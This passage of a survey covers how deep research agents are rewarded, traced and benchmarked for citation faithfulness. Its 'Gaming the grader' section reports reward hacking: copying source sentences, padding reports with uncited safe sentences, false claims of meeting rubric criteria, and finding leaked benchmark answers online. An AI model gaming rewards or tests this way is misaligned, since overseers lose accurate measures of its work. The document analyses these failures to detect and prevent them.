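On another benchmark, DeepResearchGym, O-Researcher's final model had a citation precision of 51%, the highest of the systems compared. Perplexity's deep research agent scored 31% there but 90% on DeepResearch Bench. Such a large difference suggests that the two benchmarks measure different things, so neither gives a reliable estimate of how often O-Researcher's citations are right.

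### Rewards for citations

DR Tulu also has a separate reward for citations. A judge marks how well the cited snippets support each claim (1 for full support, 0.5 for partial, 0 for none) and whether they are relevant (1 or 0):

claim score = 2 × support × relevance ÷ (support + relevance)

citation reward = 0.6 × average claim score + 0.4 × share of citations that point to a real snippet

An uncited sentence gets a claim score of 1 if the judge decides it doesn't need a citation. The formula gives these rewards for hypothetical reports whose citations all point to real snippets.

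| Report | Average claim score | Citation reward |
|---|---|---|
| Every claim has full support | 1 | 1.0 |
| Every claim has partial support | 0.67 | 0.8 |
| As above, plus an equal number of sentences that need no citation | 0.83 | 0.9 |
| Every claim cites a relevant snippet that doesn't support it | 0 | 0.4 |

A report that overstates every source can earn a reward of 0.8, and padding it with safe, trivial sentences raises the reward to 0.9. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which adapted this reward, lists transitions, summaries and reasoning steps among the sentences that need no citation. Reports often overstate their evidence in summaries, so this exemption covers some of the sentences that most need checking.

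During reinforcement learning, DR Tulu's citation precision on scientific questions rose from 65.3% to 90.5% and its recall from 51.6% to 71.6%. It's unclear how much of this came from the citation reward. Shao and colleagues continued training from step 650 to step 1,300 with and without the reward, and the average benchmark scores were about the same (60.6 with it and 61.2 without). In the main run, they turned the reward off after step 650 because it was slowing training and no longer improving results. They turned it back on for the last 650 steps, from 3,350 to 4,000, because citation performance had dropped. The reward may matter more for preventing a slow decline than for producing the initial gain.

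DR Tulu had good citation scores, but in the study of claim smoothing it overstated most of its main conclusions and opened almost none of the pages it cited. The citation reward wouldn't discourage either problem, because it checks claims one at a time against snippets.

Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, designed a reward for the evidence behind a short answer. A language model first splits a difficult question into single facts about people, places or things that the agent has to identify. A fact counts only if the response names everything involved, the cited pages support it, and other supported facts connect it to the answer. The reward is then

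reward = 0.7 × answer + 0.3 × answer × evidence

where "answer" is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it's wrong, and "evidence" is the share of facts that count, relative to the best attempt in the group. A correct answer without any evidence still earns 0.7.

The team compared three versions of a 30-billion-parameter agent on questions from BrowseComp that all three could solve. Each question contained about ten facts.

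| Training | Pages cited | Facts supported by the cited pages | Supported facts connected to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.8 | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| Plus a reward for the answer | 3.5 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| Plus a reward for the answer and evidence | 4.3 | 6.6 | 5.2 |

The second row is the best direct evidence here that rewarding only the answer leaves that answer less well supported. The agent tended to settle on an answer after checking only the last few clues. The improvement in the third row is less surprising, because the team used the same kind of check to reward the agent and to measure the improvement. That check compares each fact with all the cited pages together, so it misses facts that are supported by one cited page but attributed to another.

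Rewarding evidence improved accuracy too. With the largest context window tested, the 30-billion-parameter agent answered 24.8% of BrowseComp questions correctly, compared with 18.9% when training rewarded only correct answers. But when Zhang and colleagues raised the weight on evidence from 0.3 to 0.5 for a smaller model, its accuracy on GAIA fell from 50.2% to 42.4%.

*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi et al., 2026) rewarded a customer support agent for claims supported by the evidence it had retrieved. A checker flagged hallucinations in 8.6% of its answers, compared with 13.6% for a model trained only to imitate human replies. About a quarter of the factual claims in those replies lacked full support in the company's records, so imitation alone would have taught the agent to make unsupported claims.

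### Gaming the grader

An agent can also raise its score without improving the quality it is meant to measure, which is called *reward hacking*. For a faithfulness reward, the easiest method is to copy sentences from the sources, since a copied sentence always has support. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) found this behavior in models that write long answers from supplied passages. The usual defenses caused other problems. Keeping the model close to its original behavior prevented the extra copying, but refusals more than doubled and the answers became shorter and less informative. Penalizing copying made the model decline most questions. The paper's own method gives credit only for supported sentences that the model wrote itself.

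An agent that searches for its own evidence has more ways to game its reward. *MedAgent-R1* points out that it could retrieve very little, leaving less evidence to check its claims against, or retrieve so much that something is bound to support them. Zhang and colleagues count at most 20 cited links per response so that their agent can't increase its reward by citing everything. When they removed the requirement that facts connect to the answer, the agent learned to collect facts that fit individual clues but had nothing to do with the answer, and its accuracy on BrowseComp fell from 17.5% to 15.1%.

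Checks on whether an agent uses its notes can also be gamed. *Planner-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Deep Research with Structure-Aware Reward* (2026) includes a reward for the share of words in the agent's intermediate notes that reappear in the report. If the agent writes in its notes that traffic "may have increased" and in the report that it "increased", only "may" and "have" are lost, so the reward may barely fall even though the claim has become more certain.

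Rubrics have similar weaknesses, although most of the evidence comes from models that don't do research. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which models wrote long evaluations of their own answers to fool the grader. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model increasingly stated that its response met the rubric even though the requested explanation was missing. Late in training, all eight responses to the same prompt got full marks on 41.2% of prompts, so rubric scores could no longer be used to rank those responses.

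One way to detect gaming is to have a stronger judge from a different model family grade the same responses, as *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does. If the training judge's scores rise much faster than the stronger judge's, the model is probably gaming the training judge. To defend against this, *Rubric Dropout* hides a random subset of the criteria at each training step, while *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training begins.

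DR Tulu's training shows signs of the same problem. A version that skipped the imitation stage earned the highest reward in training but did much worse on outside benchmarks. Shao and colleagues suspect that it learned to write answers that the training judge, GPT-4.1-mini, scores highly, though the benchmarks' different rubrics could also explain the gap. DR Tulu's rubrics change during training, partly to prevent gaming. In a test on a single question, the model started answering with Python code, and new criteria penalized this until it became less common.

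### Better models and better pipelines

The reward may matter less than the model or the *pipeline*, the fixed sequence of steps that the software imposes. In the OPPO team's own results, a parallel workflow raised GPT-5's report quality from 42.9 to 49.6 without any training, while reinforcement learning in *O-Researcher* added two points. In the smoothing study, models overstated much less when given full source texts and better instructions, also without training. *Marco DeepResearch* (2026) applies checks both in training, to the data and the example trajectories, and while the agent runs.

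For citations, Shao and colleagues provide the most useful comparison, on 100 scientific questions.

| System | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with DR Tulu's search tools | 42.5% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3-8B with the same tools | 53.7% | 40.3% |
| DR Tulu (Qwen3-8B after training) | 90.5% | 71.6% |
| OpenAI deep research | 77.4% | 43.1% |
| Ai2 ScholarQA, a fixed pipeline using Claude Sonnet | 92.4% | 81.2% |

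GPT-5 did worse than the much smaller Qwen3-8B with the same tools, so a better model isn't enough. Training made a large difference, but a pipeline designed for scientific literature did slightly better without that training. These are 2025 systems, and the pipeline is specialized for this kind of question, so the ranking may not hold for newer models or other topics.

Results from commercial products are harder to interpret. On DeepResearch Bench, OpenAI's o3 had a citation accuracy of 19%, and the deep research agent based on it had 78%. OpenAI trained that agent specifically for research, so the gain could come from the training, the pipeline or both. Gemini 2.5 Pro's citation accuracy was about the same with and without Google's deep research system (81% and 82%), but the system raised the number of effective citations per report from 33 to 111.

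## Tracing a sentence back to the passage behind it

A link in a report identifies a page, but it doesn't show which passage the agent used or what the page contained when the agent read it. If the page doesn't support the sentence that cites it, a reader can't tell whether the agent misread the page, cited the wrong one or read an earlier version.

A complete trace would settle this. Here is a possible trace of one claim from the report on the invented town that closed its High Street to cars.

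| Part of the trace | Example | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | "The scheme cost £1.2 million" | The claim to check |
| Note | "Cost £1.2m (newspaper)" | What the writing agent received |
| Passage | "The council spent £1.2 million on the scheme", fourth paragraph | Whether the note matches the source |
| Page version | A saved copy of the article | What the page contained when the agent read it |
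| Time of retrieval | 3 June 2026, 10:42 | Whether the agent read it before or after a correction |

The last two parts matter when a page changes. Suppose that a week later the newspaper corrects its misprint to £2.1 million. A reader who follows the link will think the agent copied the figure wrongly, but the saved copy shows that the newspaper made the mistake.

### Three ways to attach a citation

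An agent can cite while it writes. The model receives numbered sources and puts a source's number after each sentence. Software can reject numbers that match no source, which guarantees that each link leads to something the agent retrieved, but the model may still cite the wrong source.

A separate component can instead add citations afterwards by searching for a passage that supports each finished sentence. If it judges support accurately, a reader who follows the link will find the claim there. But the citation doesn't show where the claim came from, because the component searched for the passage after the sentence was written.

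An agent can also select passages first and write only from those. Because the agent has the supporting passage before it writes the sentence, the passage is a more plausible source. But the agent can still overstate the passage or add a detail from its training.

The origin of a claim matters because a search that looks only for support can find it even for an invented claim. Suppose the model invents the claim that the High Street scheme removed 45 parking spaces. If each relevant page independently has a 5% chance of giving that figure, a search through 50 pages will find at least one match 92% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). The report will cite that page, and the reader won't learn that the other pages give different figures.

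Removing a source and running the agent again is a better test of where an answer came from. Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti (2026) did this in *MuninAI*, with an assistant that a research group can run on its own computers and with its own collection of papers. They asked it 50 multiple-choice questions that each depended on one paper, with internet access turned off. Using Qwen3.8-27B, the assistant answered 27 correctly. After they removed the papers, it declined to answer 24 of those 27, got one wrong and got two right. The two correct answers must have come from another document, the model's training or a lucky guess.

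### Sentence numbers and exact quotes

A model that types out a quotation can get it wrong. It is safer to have the model return only a sentence number and have software copy that sentence from the stored source. Anthropic's Citations feature for developers takes a similar approach, dividing the supplied documents into sentences and returning the text and position of those Claude cited. This guarantees that the quoted text appears in the source, but not that it supports the claim.

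MuninAI's reading agent follows a *quote-or-abstain* rule. It must give the exact sentence that supports its answer or report that the document doesn't contain the answer. It uses a different label when it couldn't read the document, so a failed download doesn't look like a negative finding.

The agent can still misread the sentence it quotes. Fischer and colleagues put the rate at about 9% of positive answers, although the appendix they cite doesn't contain this figure. The agent can also quote the wrong paper. If a model makes up an identifier that happens to belong to another paper, the agent may quote that paper accurately, and checking the quotation won't reveal the mistake. MuninAI therefore accepts titles as well as identifiers, and logs any identifier that appeared in neither the user's question nor earlier results.

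For longer reports, MuninAI stores each finding with separate fields for the claim, value, unit, quotation and source. The agent writes from the quotations instead of paraphrases. Each citation records whether the agent read the full text, the abstract or only a snippet, which would help a reader decide how much weight to give it.

In a test on 199 questions about biology papers, MuninAI answered using two Qwen models, and an automatic checker found support for 54 to 63% of its claims. The figure was 28 to 29% when the same models were given only the top five search results. The checker counts claims that need two passages as unsupported, so the true figures are probably higher. Fischer and colleagues suggest that most of the unsupported claims combine several passages. They also report that in a separate test, none of the papers the system cited from its collection were invented. But that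 test can't rule out fabricated claims, because a fabricated claim can cite a real paper.

### Evidence stores

*VeriTrace* (Zhao, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent that builds a store of evidence as it searches. Each record contains a verbatim quote, a summary, the page's URL, the requirement it addresses and the search task that produced it. A planner attaches two to five records to each point in the report, and the writing model receives those records when it writes that point.

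VeriTrace also gives each page separate scores from 1 to 5 for relevance and credibility. If the evidence is relevant but not credible, the agent looks for a more authoritative source. Separate scores help because a poor source can match a question perfectly.

Even so, only 68% of VeriTrace's citations on DeepResearch Bench were accurate with one set of models, and 73% with another. Several other systems scored 75 to 78%, but they used different models, and Zhao and colleagues didn't test VeriTrace without the store, so the gap doesn't show that the store makes citations worse. They acknowledge that their system can't fully prevent citations from drifting away from their sources.

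VeriTrace's evidence records don't include the time of retrieval or a copy of the page. Chen and Bao's system for updating reports stores both. At each update, it downloads the page again and compares it with the stored copy character by character. If the two are less than 90% similar, a language model identifies which claims have changed. This comparison catches a rewritten article but can miss a small correction. Changing £1.2 million to £2.1 million alters only two characters, so two versions of a 5,000-character article would still be more than 99.9% similar.

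### How VeriTrail follows a claim

VeriTrail, a research method from Microsoft, checks text that has passed through several rounds of writing. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *VeriTrail*, represent a run as a graph. Each source passage, note, summary and final answer is a point, and an arrow from one text to another means that the first was an input to the second. Starting from the final answer, the method works backwards:

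1. A language model splits the answer into claims. VeriTrail checks each one separately.
2. Software takes the texts that were direct inputs to the answer, divides them into sentences and numbers the sentences.
3. A model selects the numbers of all sentences that strongly imply that any part of the claim is true or false, and summarizes them. Software discards any number that doesn't exist.
4. A model decides whether the evidence fully supports the claim, doesn't fully support it or is inconclusive. It reads original source passages in full but sees only the summary of evidence from intermediate texts. If step 3 found no evidence, the verdict is "not fully supported".
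5. VeriTrail moves back one layer. After a "fully supported" or "inconclusive" verdict, it checks only the inputs to the texts that supplied evidence. After "not fully supported", it checks the inputs to every text it has just examined, in case it overlooked something. It skips texts it has already checked, but keeps any source passages that supplied evidence for the next verdict.
6. Steps 2 to 5 repeat until only those source passages remain, in which case the latest verdict is final. If nothing remains to check, or if the claim receives a set number of "not fully supported" verdicts in a row, the final verdict is "not fully supported".

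To locate an error, VeriTrail works back from the report, finds the last round in which the claim was fully supported, and assigns the error to the layer that supplied the evidence in that round. Suppose a council's web page states that it "will consider" closing Mill Lane. A subagent writes in its note that the council "will close" it, and the orchestrator's summary and the report repeat this. VeriTrail finds support in the summary and the note but not on the page, so it assigns the error to the note.

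If the claim never had support, the error arose in the final answer. Microsoft's *VeriTrail* gives the example of a claim that problems with repairing electric-car batteries contribute to weak car sales in China. The closest sentence the model had received said only that such problems "may also contribute" to weak sales.

A successful trace shows a route by which a claim may have reached the report. It can't prove the claim took that route, because the graph records what each model received, not what it used.

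### Detection rates and cost

Metropolitansky and Larson tested VeriTrail on 734 claims from summaries of 22 books and 560 claims from answers to questions about 1,479 news articles. People had judged whether the sources supported each claim. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for books and the second for news. VeriTrail and the similarity search used GPT-4o.

| Method | Unsupported claims caught | Flagged claims that were unsupported | Cost per claim |
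|---|---|---|---|
| VeriTrail, stopping after one "not fully supported" verdict | 87%, 90% | 44%, 55% | $0.90, $1.22 |
| VeriTrail, stopping after three in a row | 71%, 56% | 76%, 85% | $1.20, $2.12 |
| Checking the 15 most similar source passages | 70%, 58% | 40%, 66% | $0.12, $0.04 |
| Giving Gemini 1.5 Pro the whole source | 31%, 70% | 34%, 29% | $0.38, $3.37 |
| Giving GPT-4.1 Mini as much of the source as fits | 18%, 29% | 68%, 61% | $0.06, $0.54 |

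About 14 in every 100 claims in the book summaries were unsupported. If VeriTrail stopped after one negative verdict, it would catch about 12 of those 14 but also wrongly flag about 15 supported claims. If it stopped after three, it would catch 10 and wrongly flag about 3. The first setting suits cases where a person reviews the flagged claims. If software deletes them automatically, the second setting would remove far fewer supported claims.

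VeriTrail's advantage over ordinary checking comes partly from having a model read for evidence. On a smaller sample, Metropolitansky and Larson kept the tracing but chose evidence by similarity instead. The best version of this hybrid beat ordinary similarity search on the news answers but did worse on the book summaries. Tracing therefore doesn't always improve error detection, but it does let VeriTrail locate the errors.

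These tests used fixed collections and models from 2023 to 2025. Web research adds problems they didn't cover, such as pages that change or fail to load.

### Checking a report before release

At the GPT-4o prices in the table, checking a 100-claim report with VeriTrail would cost $90 to $212. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, and stopping after one negative verdict, VeriTrail cost $9 to $14 per 100 claims and still outperformed the other methods overall. Human checking cost $165 to $241 per 100 claims.

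Simpler checks use far fewer resources. After each answer, MuninAI checks whether the web addresses, papers and authors' names in it appeared in its tool results, and attaches a warning if it can't verify a reference. This can catch a citation that the model produced from memory, but not a citation to a real paper that doesn't support the claim.

Rereading the source can also catch a changed number or a missing hedge. But checking each citation separately won't reveal omitted evidence, and it can miss the smoothing that Singha Roy and colleagues measured. Correcting the failures can reduce coverage, as it did in Chaganti's experiment.

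A checker that uses the same model as the writer may repeat the writer's mistakes. Suppose a report contains ten unfaithful claims and a checker normally catches 80% of them, leaving two. If five of the ten come from passages that the model misreads every time, the checker catches only four of the other five, and six remain. VeriTrail's results don't show the size of this effect, because a different model, GPT-4o, checked the book summaries that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 wrote.

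Using a different model avoids some shared mistakes, but that model also has to check accurately. Fischer and colleagues used MiniCheck, a small model from a different family. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.95 at detecting unsupported content in answers to questions, but only 0.71 and 0.72 on two other tasks, one of them summarization. A research report is more like a summary than a short answer, so the 0.95 may be a poor guide to how well MiniCheck would check a report.

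### What commercial products disclose

VeriTrail needs every intermediate text, which commercial deep research products don't normally provide. What an outsider can establish depends on what the product shows.

| What the outsider sees | Example | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A report and its links | Gemini Deep Research, in the study of claim smoothing | Which pages the agent opened and which passages it used |
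| Searches and summaries without a plan | Grok, in DeepHalluBench | Whether the agent planned to cover the whole question |
| Search results with encrypted page content | Anthropic's search tool for developers | How much of each page the model received |

The amount can differ for the same product, since the DeepHalluBench researchers were able to extract Gemini's plans and summaries from its website.

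A reader who has only the report and its links can check whether a cited page currently supports a claim. But without knowing everything the agent retrieved, the reader can't reliably tell whether the agent made up an unsupported claim or cited the wrong source for it, or whether it ignored a missing study or never found it.

A partial record can also mislead. When Fischer and colleagues first measured how many of MuninAI's claims had support, their logs left out passages from two retrieval steps. MuninAI seemed only one or two percentage points better than a simple search, and the result was the same for two models across three runs. With the missing passages included, the difference was 26 to 34 points. Fischer and colleagues could correct this because they had access to the whole system, which outside auditors of commercial products don't have.

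## How report-length outputs are evaluated

Most evaluations of research agents start with only a finished report and its links. Software can check a short factual answer, such as who designed a certain bridge, by comparing it with the right answer. It can't check a report on whether a town should close its main street to cars this way, because two good reports could use different studies and recommend different things. Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*, consider it almost impossible to establish a standard answer to a complex research question.

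Evaluators grade the parts of a report they can check, such as its citations, or grade the whole report against a list of criteria. Language-model judges do most of this grading because human grading is slow. Du and colleagues needed 225 hours of expert time to have three people score each of 200 reports.

### Grading citations step by step

Automated citation checks usually follow five steps, and the evaluator has to make choices at each one.

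1. **Split the report into claims.** If one of the four facts in a sentence is wrong, the sentence scores 0 out of 1 as a single claim, but 3 out of 4 if each fact is a separate claim.
2. **Pair each claim with its citations.** The evaluator decides whether claims without a citation count as failures or drop out of the score.
3. **Obtain the source.** Some pages are behind paywalls or block the software. The evaluator can exclude those citations or fail them. The software may also cut long pages short.
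4. **Judge support.** A model compares the claim with the page. The evaluator decides what to do when the page supports only part of the claim.
5. **Aggregate.** If one report has 9 supported citations out of 10 and another has 50 out of 100, the average of the two reports is 70%, but the share of all citations with support is 54%.

Suppose a report makes 20 claims that need a citation, and 16 of them have one link each. Ten of the linked pages fully support their claims, although one does so only near the end of a long page. Two support only part of their claims, two don't support them at all, and two are behind paywalls. The first row of the table uses the most lenient choices, and each later row makes one choice stricter.

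| Choice | Supported claims | Claims counted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most lenient | 12 | 14 | 86% |
| Paywalled pages count as failures | 12 | 16 | 75% |
| The software cuts long pages short | 11 | 16 | 69% |
| Partial support counts as a failure | 9 | 16 | 56% |
| Uncited claims count as failures | 9 | 20 | 45% |

The score falls by almost half, although the report and its sources are the same throughout.

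Uncited claims can make up much of a report. In Chaganti's laptop experiment, 58% of cited claims had support when the model saw the longest extracts, but 54 to 58% of the sentences in those reports had no citation. Some of those sentences didn't need one, but the 58% support rate still covers less than half of the text. The checker gave each cited claim a probability of support and accepted those above 0.5. Moving that threshold between 0.3 and 0.7 changed the percentages, but longer extracts still helped.

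### DeepResearch Bench

Many of the scores that developers publish come from DeepResearch Bench, which has 100 research tasks, half in English and half in Chinese. Du and colleagues sorted 44,019 real user requests into 22 subjects, then had experienced specialists write tasks in similar proportions. The benchmark has two scores, RACE for the quality of the report and FACT for its citations.

For RACE, a language-model judge first decides how much weight each task should give to comprehensiveness, depth, following instructions and readability. It then writes criteria for each of these and scores the report alongside a reference report on the same task. The final score compares the two weighted totals:

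RACE = report's total ÷ (report's total + reference's total)

Du and colleagues compare each report with a reference report because judges tended to give every report a high score when they saw it alone. A report's final score is its rating divided by the sum of its rating and the reference's, so a report as good as the reference scores 50%. If the reference earns 8 out of 10, a perfect report scores only 10/18, or 56%, so a gap of a few percentage points can be substantial. Gemini Deep Research wrote the references in April 2025, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the judge, which could favor Google's agent.

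For FACT, a model extracts each statement that has a link, removes duplicates and judges whether the linked page supports the statement:

citation accuracy = average over tasks of (supported pairs ÷ all pairs)

effective citations = supported pairs in all tasks ÷ number of tasks

A pair is one statement and one link. A report without links gets a citation accuracy of zero, but uncited statements don't affect the score of a report that has links.

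These results from 2025 show how little the two scores can have to do with each other.

| System | RACE | Citation accuracy | Effective citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 48.9 | 81% | 111.2 |
| OpenAI deep research | 47.0 | 78% | 40.8 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 42.3 | 90% | 31.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 40.7 | 94% | 32.5 |
| Perplexity Sonar Reasoning Pro | 40.2 | 39% | 8.4 |

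The last two systems have almost the same RACE score, but one has a citation accuracy of 94% and the other 39%. In Papernotes' *DeepResearch Bench*, a summary of a later version of the paper, an open-source agent running on GPT-5 has a higher RACE score than Gemini's agent (50.6 against 49.7) but a citation accuracy of 33%.

RACE can't detect unfaithful claims because the judge gets two reports and a list of criteria, but not the sources. The software also cleans up the citations beforehand, because long or complicated ones can distort the judge's scores. An invented statistic can therefore make a report seem deeper, which may be why TrajectoryKit's quality score didn't reflect its many unsupported claims.

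Published RACE scores have risen since 2025, but they don't measure whether citations have improved. Machine Heart's *What Does DeepResearch Bench Measure?* reports that Nvidia presented its AI-Q agent as the leader at its GTC 2026 conference, with a score of 55.95. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026) later reported a record 58.03 for DuMate-DeepResearch, which means the judge rated its reports about 1.4 times as highly as Gemini's from April 2025.

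### Later benchmarks

*DeepResearch Bench II* (2026) replaces the judge's own criteria with specific ones taken from reports by human experts. It argues that criteria written by language models can differ from what experts value, and that vague criteria force the judge to rely on its own knowledge. As with DR Tulu's rubrics, naming the exact fact makes it harder for an invented one to earn points. The benchmark has 132 tasks and 9,430 criteria, about 71 per task, and experts spent more than 400 hours reviewing them, according to the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026). Yan and colleagues reported scores on the benchmark of 61.95% for DuMate and 54.50% for AI-Q.

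Specific criteria work as an answer key for only part of a report. If none of the 71 criteria covers parking, an invented number of parking spaces does not lower the report's score.

Some benchmarks concentrate on what a report leaves out. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DRBench Pro*, built 44,102 criteria for 144 tasks from networks of related Wikipedia topics. They measure breadth across the main topics and depth within them, then combine the two:

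overall coverage = √(breadth × depth)

*RubricAtlas* (2026) takes recurring questions from expert reports and checks which ones an agent's report analyzes. A report with 80% breadth and 40% depth scores 57%, which was also the best overall score among 16 agents. The score does not cover whether the arguments are valid, because the paper's general rules for judging this need more testing.

Other benchmarks check which sources a report cites. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for expert reports, describes RigorousBench, which gives credit for citing links on a list of trustworthy sources. A report can earn this credit even if the cited page doesn't support the sentence that cites it.

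### DRACO

Perplexity built DRACO from real requests to its own deep research product and also competes in it. *DRACO* (2026) describes 100 tasks in ten fields, such as law, medicine and shopping. Experts wrote an average of 39 criteria per task, about half of them on factual accuracy. Each criterion has a weight, which is negative if it describes a fault:

score = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total of all positive weights

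Suppose a rubric offers 25 points and deducts 10 for presenting a correlation as a cause. A report that earns all 25 points but makes that mistake scores 15/25, or 60%. A report can lose 500 points for dangerous medical advice, which would reduce its score to 0%, since negative scores count as 0%.

Perplexity's agent came first with 70.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with search tools at 59.8% and Gemini Deep Research at 59.0%. Parts of the design made the test harder for Perplexity. The tasks came from requests where its users had seemed dissatisfied, and experts had to revise any rubric on which its agent scored above 90%. But the tasks also reflect what Perplexity's customers ask for, the company chose the main judge using an internal study, and its agent ran on a 2026 model while the OpenAI agents dated from June 2025.

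Every system scored higher on presentation than on factual accuracy or citations. Gemini's agent scored 87% on presentation, 55% on factual accuracy and 52% on citations, so a reader who judged its reports by their presentation would overrate them.

Steel.dev's *DRACO* (2026) leaderboard, last updated on 23 June, ranks Claude Mythos 5 first with 86.4%. Anthropic ran that test itself, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, so the result isn't comparable with Perplexity's 70.5%. According to the leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% with the same judge but 58.8% in another company's test with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge.

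### How well judges agree with people

Du and colleagues compared RACE's scores with the average scores of three experts on 50 tasks. Given two reports on the same task, RACE and the expert average rated the same one higher 71% of the time, compared with 59% for a judge with a simple prompt. Pairs of experts agreed 68% of the time. RACE's agreement rate may be higher than that because the average of three experts' scores is more stable than one expert's scores.

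A judge at 71% can still rank systems correctly over many tasks, because some of its errors cancel out, but it is much less useful for deciding which of two particular reports is better. Du and colleagues also report a correlation above 0.99 between RACE and the experts, but this is based on the average scores of only four agents. The judge with the simple prompt reached almost the same correlation.

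Deciding whether a page supports a statement is easier than grading a whole report. In a sample of 100 statements, the FACT judge agreed with people on 96% of the statements they considered supported and 92% of those they considered unsupported. At those rates, a system with a true citation accuracy of 80% would score about 78%, and one with 40% would score about 43%.

The choice of judge has a larger effect. *DRACO* gives scores from three judges for the same systems.

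| System | Gemini 3 Pro as judge | Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | GPT-5.2 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (Opus 4.6) | 70.5 | 75.5 | 50.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with search | 59.8 | 70.1 | 42.7 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 59.0 | 61.4 | 37.8 |
| OpenAI deep research (o3) | 52.1 | 49.4 | 31.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 46.7 | 58.7 | 31.9 |

The paper concludes that the ranking is stable, but this is true only near the top. OpenAI's agent beat Claude Opus 4.5 by five points when Gemini was the judge and lost to it by nine when Claude was the judge. The same change of judge increased Claude Opus 4.6's lead over Gemini's agent from one point to nine. Judges may favor models from their own company, though three judges are too few to establish this.

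Judges may also favor long reports. OpenAI's o3 agent wrote almost three times as much as Perplexity's best version and scored 18 points lower, so length alone doesn't guarantee a high score. To measure any such bias, researchers would need to pad a report without adding information and grade both versions.

### When the experts are wrong

Researchers usually treat expert labels as correct when they test a judge. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) also tested the experts. PhD-level specialists checked reports on questions they had written themselves, in fields where they had published. They decided whether the wider literature supported each claim, so the study concerns factual accuracy rather than faithfulness to the cited page.

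A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers. The team made most of these by taking a real sentence from a report and introducing an error, for example by reversing cause and effect or removing a qualifier. The experts labeled only 60.8% of the hidden tests correctly.

Of the 143 hidden tests, 120 contained a planted error, so the experts' 39% error rate mostly reflects how often they miss errors, not how often they mislabel ordinary claims. Someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84%.

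The team then had the experts audit the labels in three more rounds. In each round, an AI agent checked the claims and gave evidence wherever it disagreed with the current label. An expert compared this evidence with the existing explanation and changed the label only if the agent's case was stronger. Accuracy on the hidden tests rose to about 80% after the first audit and 90.9% after the third. In the first audit, experts corrected their own mistakes on 22% of the tests after seeing a correct verdict from the agent, and a wrong verdict misled them on only 3%. The three audits together took about half as much expert time as the original labeling.

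Repeated auditing can also shift the labels toward the agents' verdicts. The last two rounds used the team's own checker, DeepFact-Eval, which then scored 83.4% against the finished labels, compared with 69.1% for the best alternative. This lead may be inflated because DeepFact-Eval helped produce those labels. The team acknowledges this risk and plans new expert audits whenever updates have changed more than 5% of the labels.

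Of the 501 claims in the main test set that had no planted error, 27% lacked support in the literature. The team chose important and risky claims, so the rate for whole reports is probably lower. A citation check would have missed any unsupported claim that had no citation or that accurately repeated a mistaken source.

DeepFact-Eval costs $1.16 per claim, or $116 for a report with 100 claims. Checking related claims in groups of ten reduces the cost to $21 but also lowers accuracy to 76.3%.

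### When agents find the answers online

An agent that searches the open web may find the benchmark it is being tested on. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, ran Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch on six sets of medical questions. On MedMCQA, which comes from Indian entrance exams, the agent retrieved about a quarter of the questions along with their answers. It answered about 95% of those correctly, compared with 87% overall.

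Their estimate that leaks raise scores by up to 4% is rough. It seems to come from 149 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. The agent answered 24.8% of all the questions correctly, but only 20.8% of those for which its searches returned no link to a likely source of test questions. Those questions may have been harder. The team detected a leaked answer for only three of the 149 questions, which could add at most two points to the score.

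Leaks can also be common without changing the score much. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a set of US medical exam questions. But it scored 99% with search and 97% without it.

These were short-answer tests, and nobody has measured the effect on report scores in the same way. Reports have no single answer to copy, but an agent could take the exact facts to include from a published rubric. DRACO's tasks and rubrics are public. If a benchmark is built from expert reports, the agent could also find the original report. Using it would be good research, but the score would then depend heavily on finding that one document.

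Developers can block pages known to contain a test's answers, as Anthropic did for Humanity's Last Exam in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, but a blocklist misses copies on other sites. Restricting the search to selected sources doesn't always help. Valyu, an agent that seems to search curated sources such as PubMed, found no leaked answers on MedQA but had a leakage rate of 78% on a test made from PubMed articles. Wang and colleagues recommend giving every agent the same closed collection of documents. This prevents leaks, but the test no longer measures how the agent performs on the open web.

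### What a trustworthy evaluation would report

A single percentage hides most of these choices. A reader could interpret the result much better if the evaluators published:

- **The verdict counts.** For the 20-claim report above, these would be ten claims with full support, two with partial support, two with none, two with pages the software couldn't open and four without a citation. Readers could then apply their own rules.
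- **Separate scores for faithfulness, factual accuracy, coverage and writing.** A good score for writing can otherwise compensate for invented facts.
- **The judge's error rates on supported and unsupported claims.** If 90% of claims have support, a judge that accepts everything agrees with people 90% of the time and catches no errors.
- **Results from judges made by different companies.** Evaluators should also disclose whether they sell one of the products in the test.
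- **The uncertainty from the choice of tasks.** *DRACO* gives Perplexity's score as 70.5 ± 0.3, but the 0.3 only reflects grading the same reports again. If scores had a standard deviation of 20 points across tasks, the average of 100 tasks would have a standard error of two points.
- **The model version, the dates of the runs and the pages the agent opened.** Without the pages, nobody can check whether the agent found the rubric or the answers.

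## What audits of commercial products found

Auditors test a product as its customers use it, usually by entering questions on its website and checking the finished reports. They rarely see the agent's intermediate steps, and the company may replace the underlying model before they publish their findings.

### DeepTRACE

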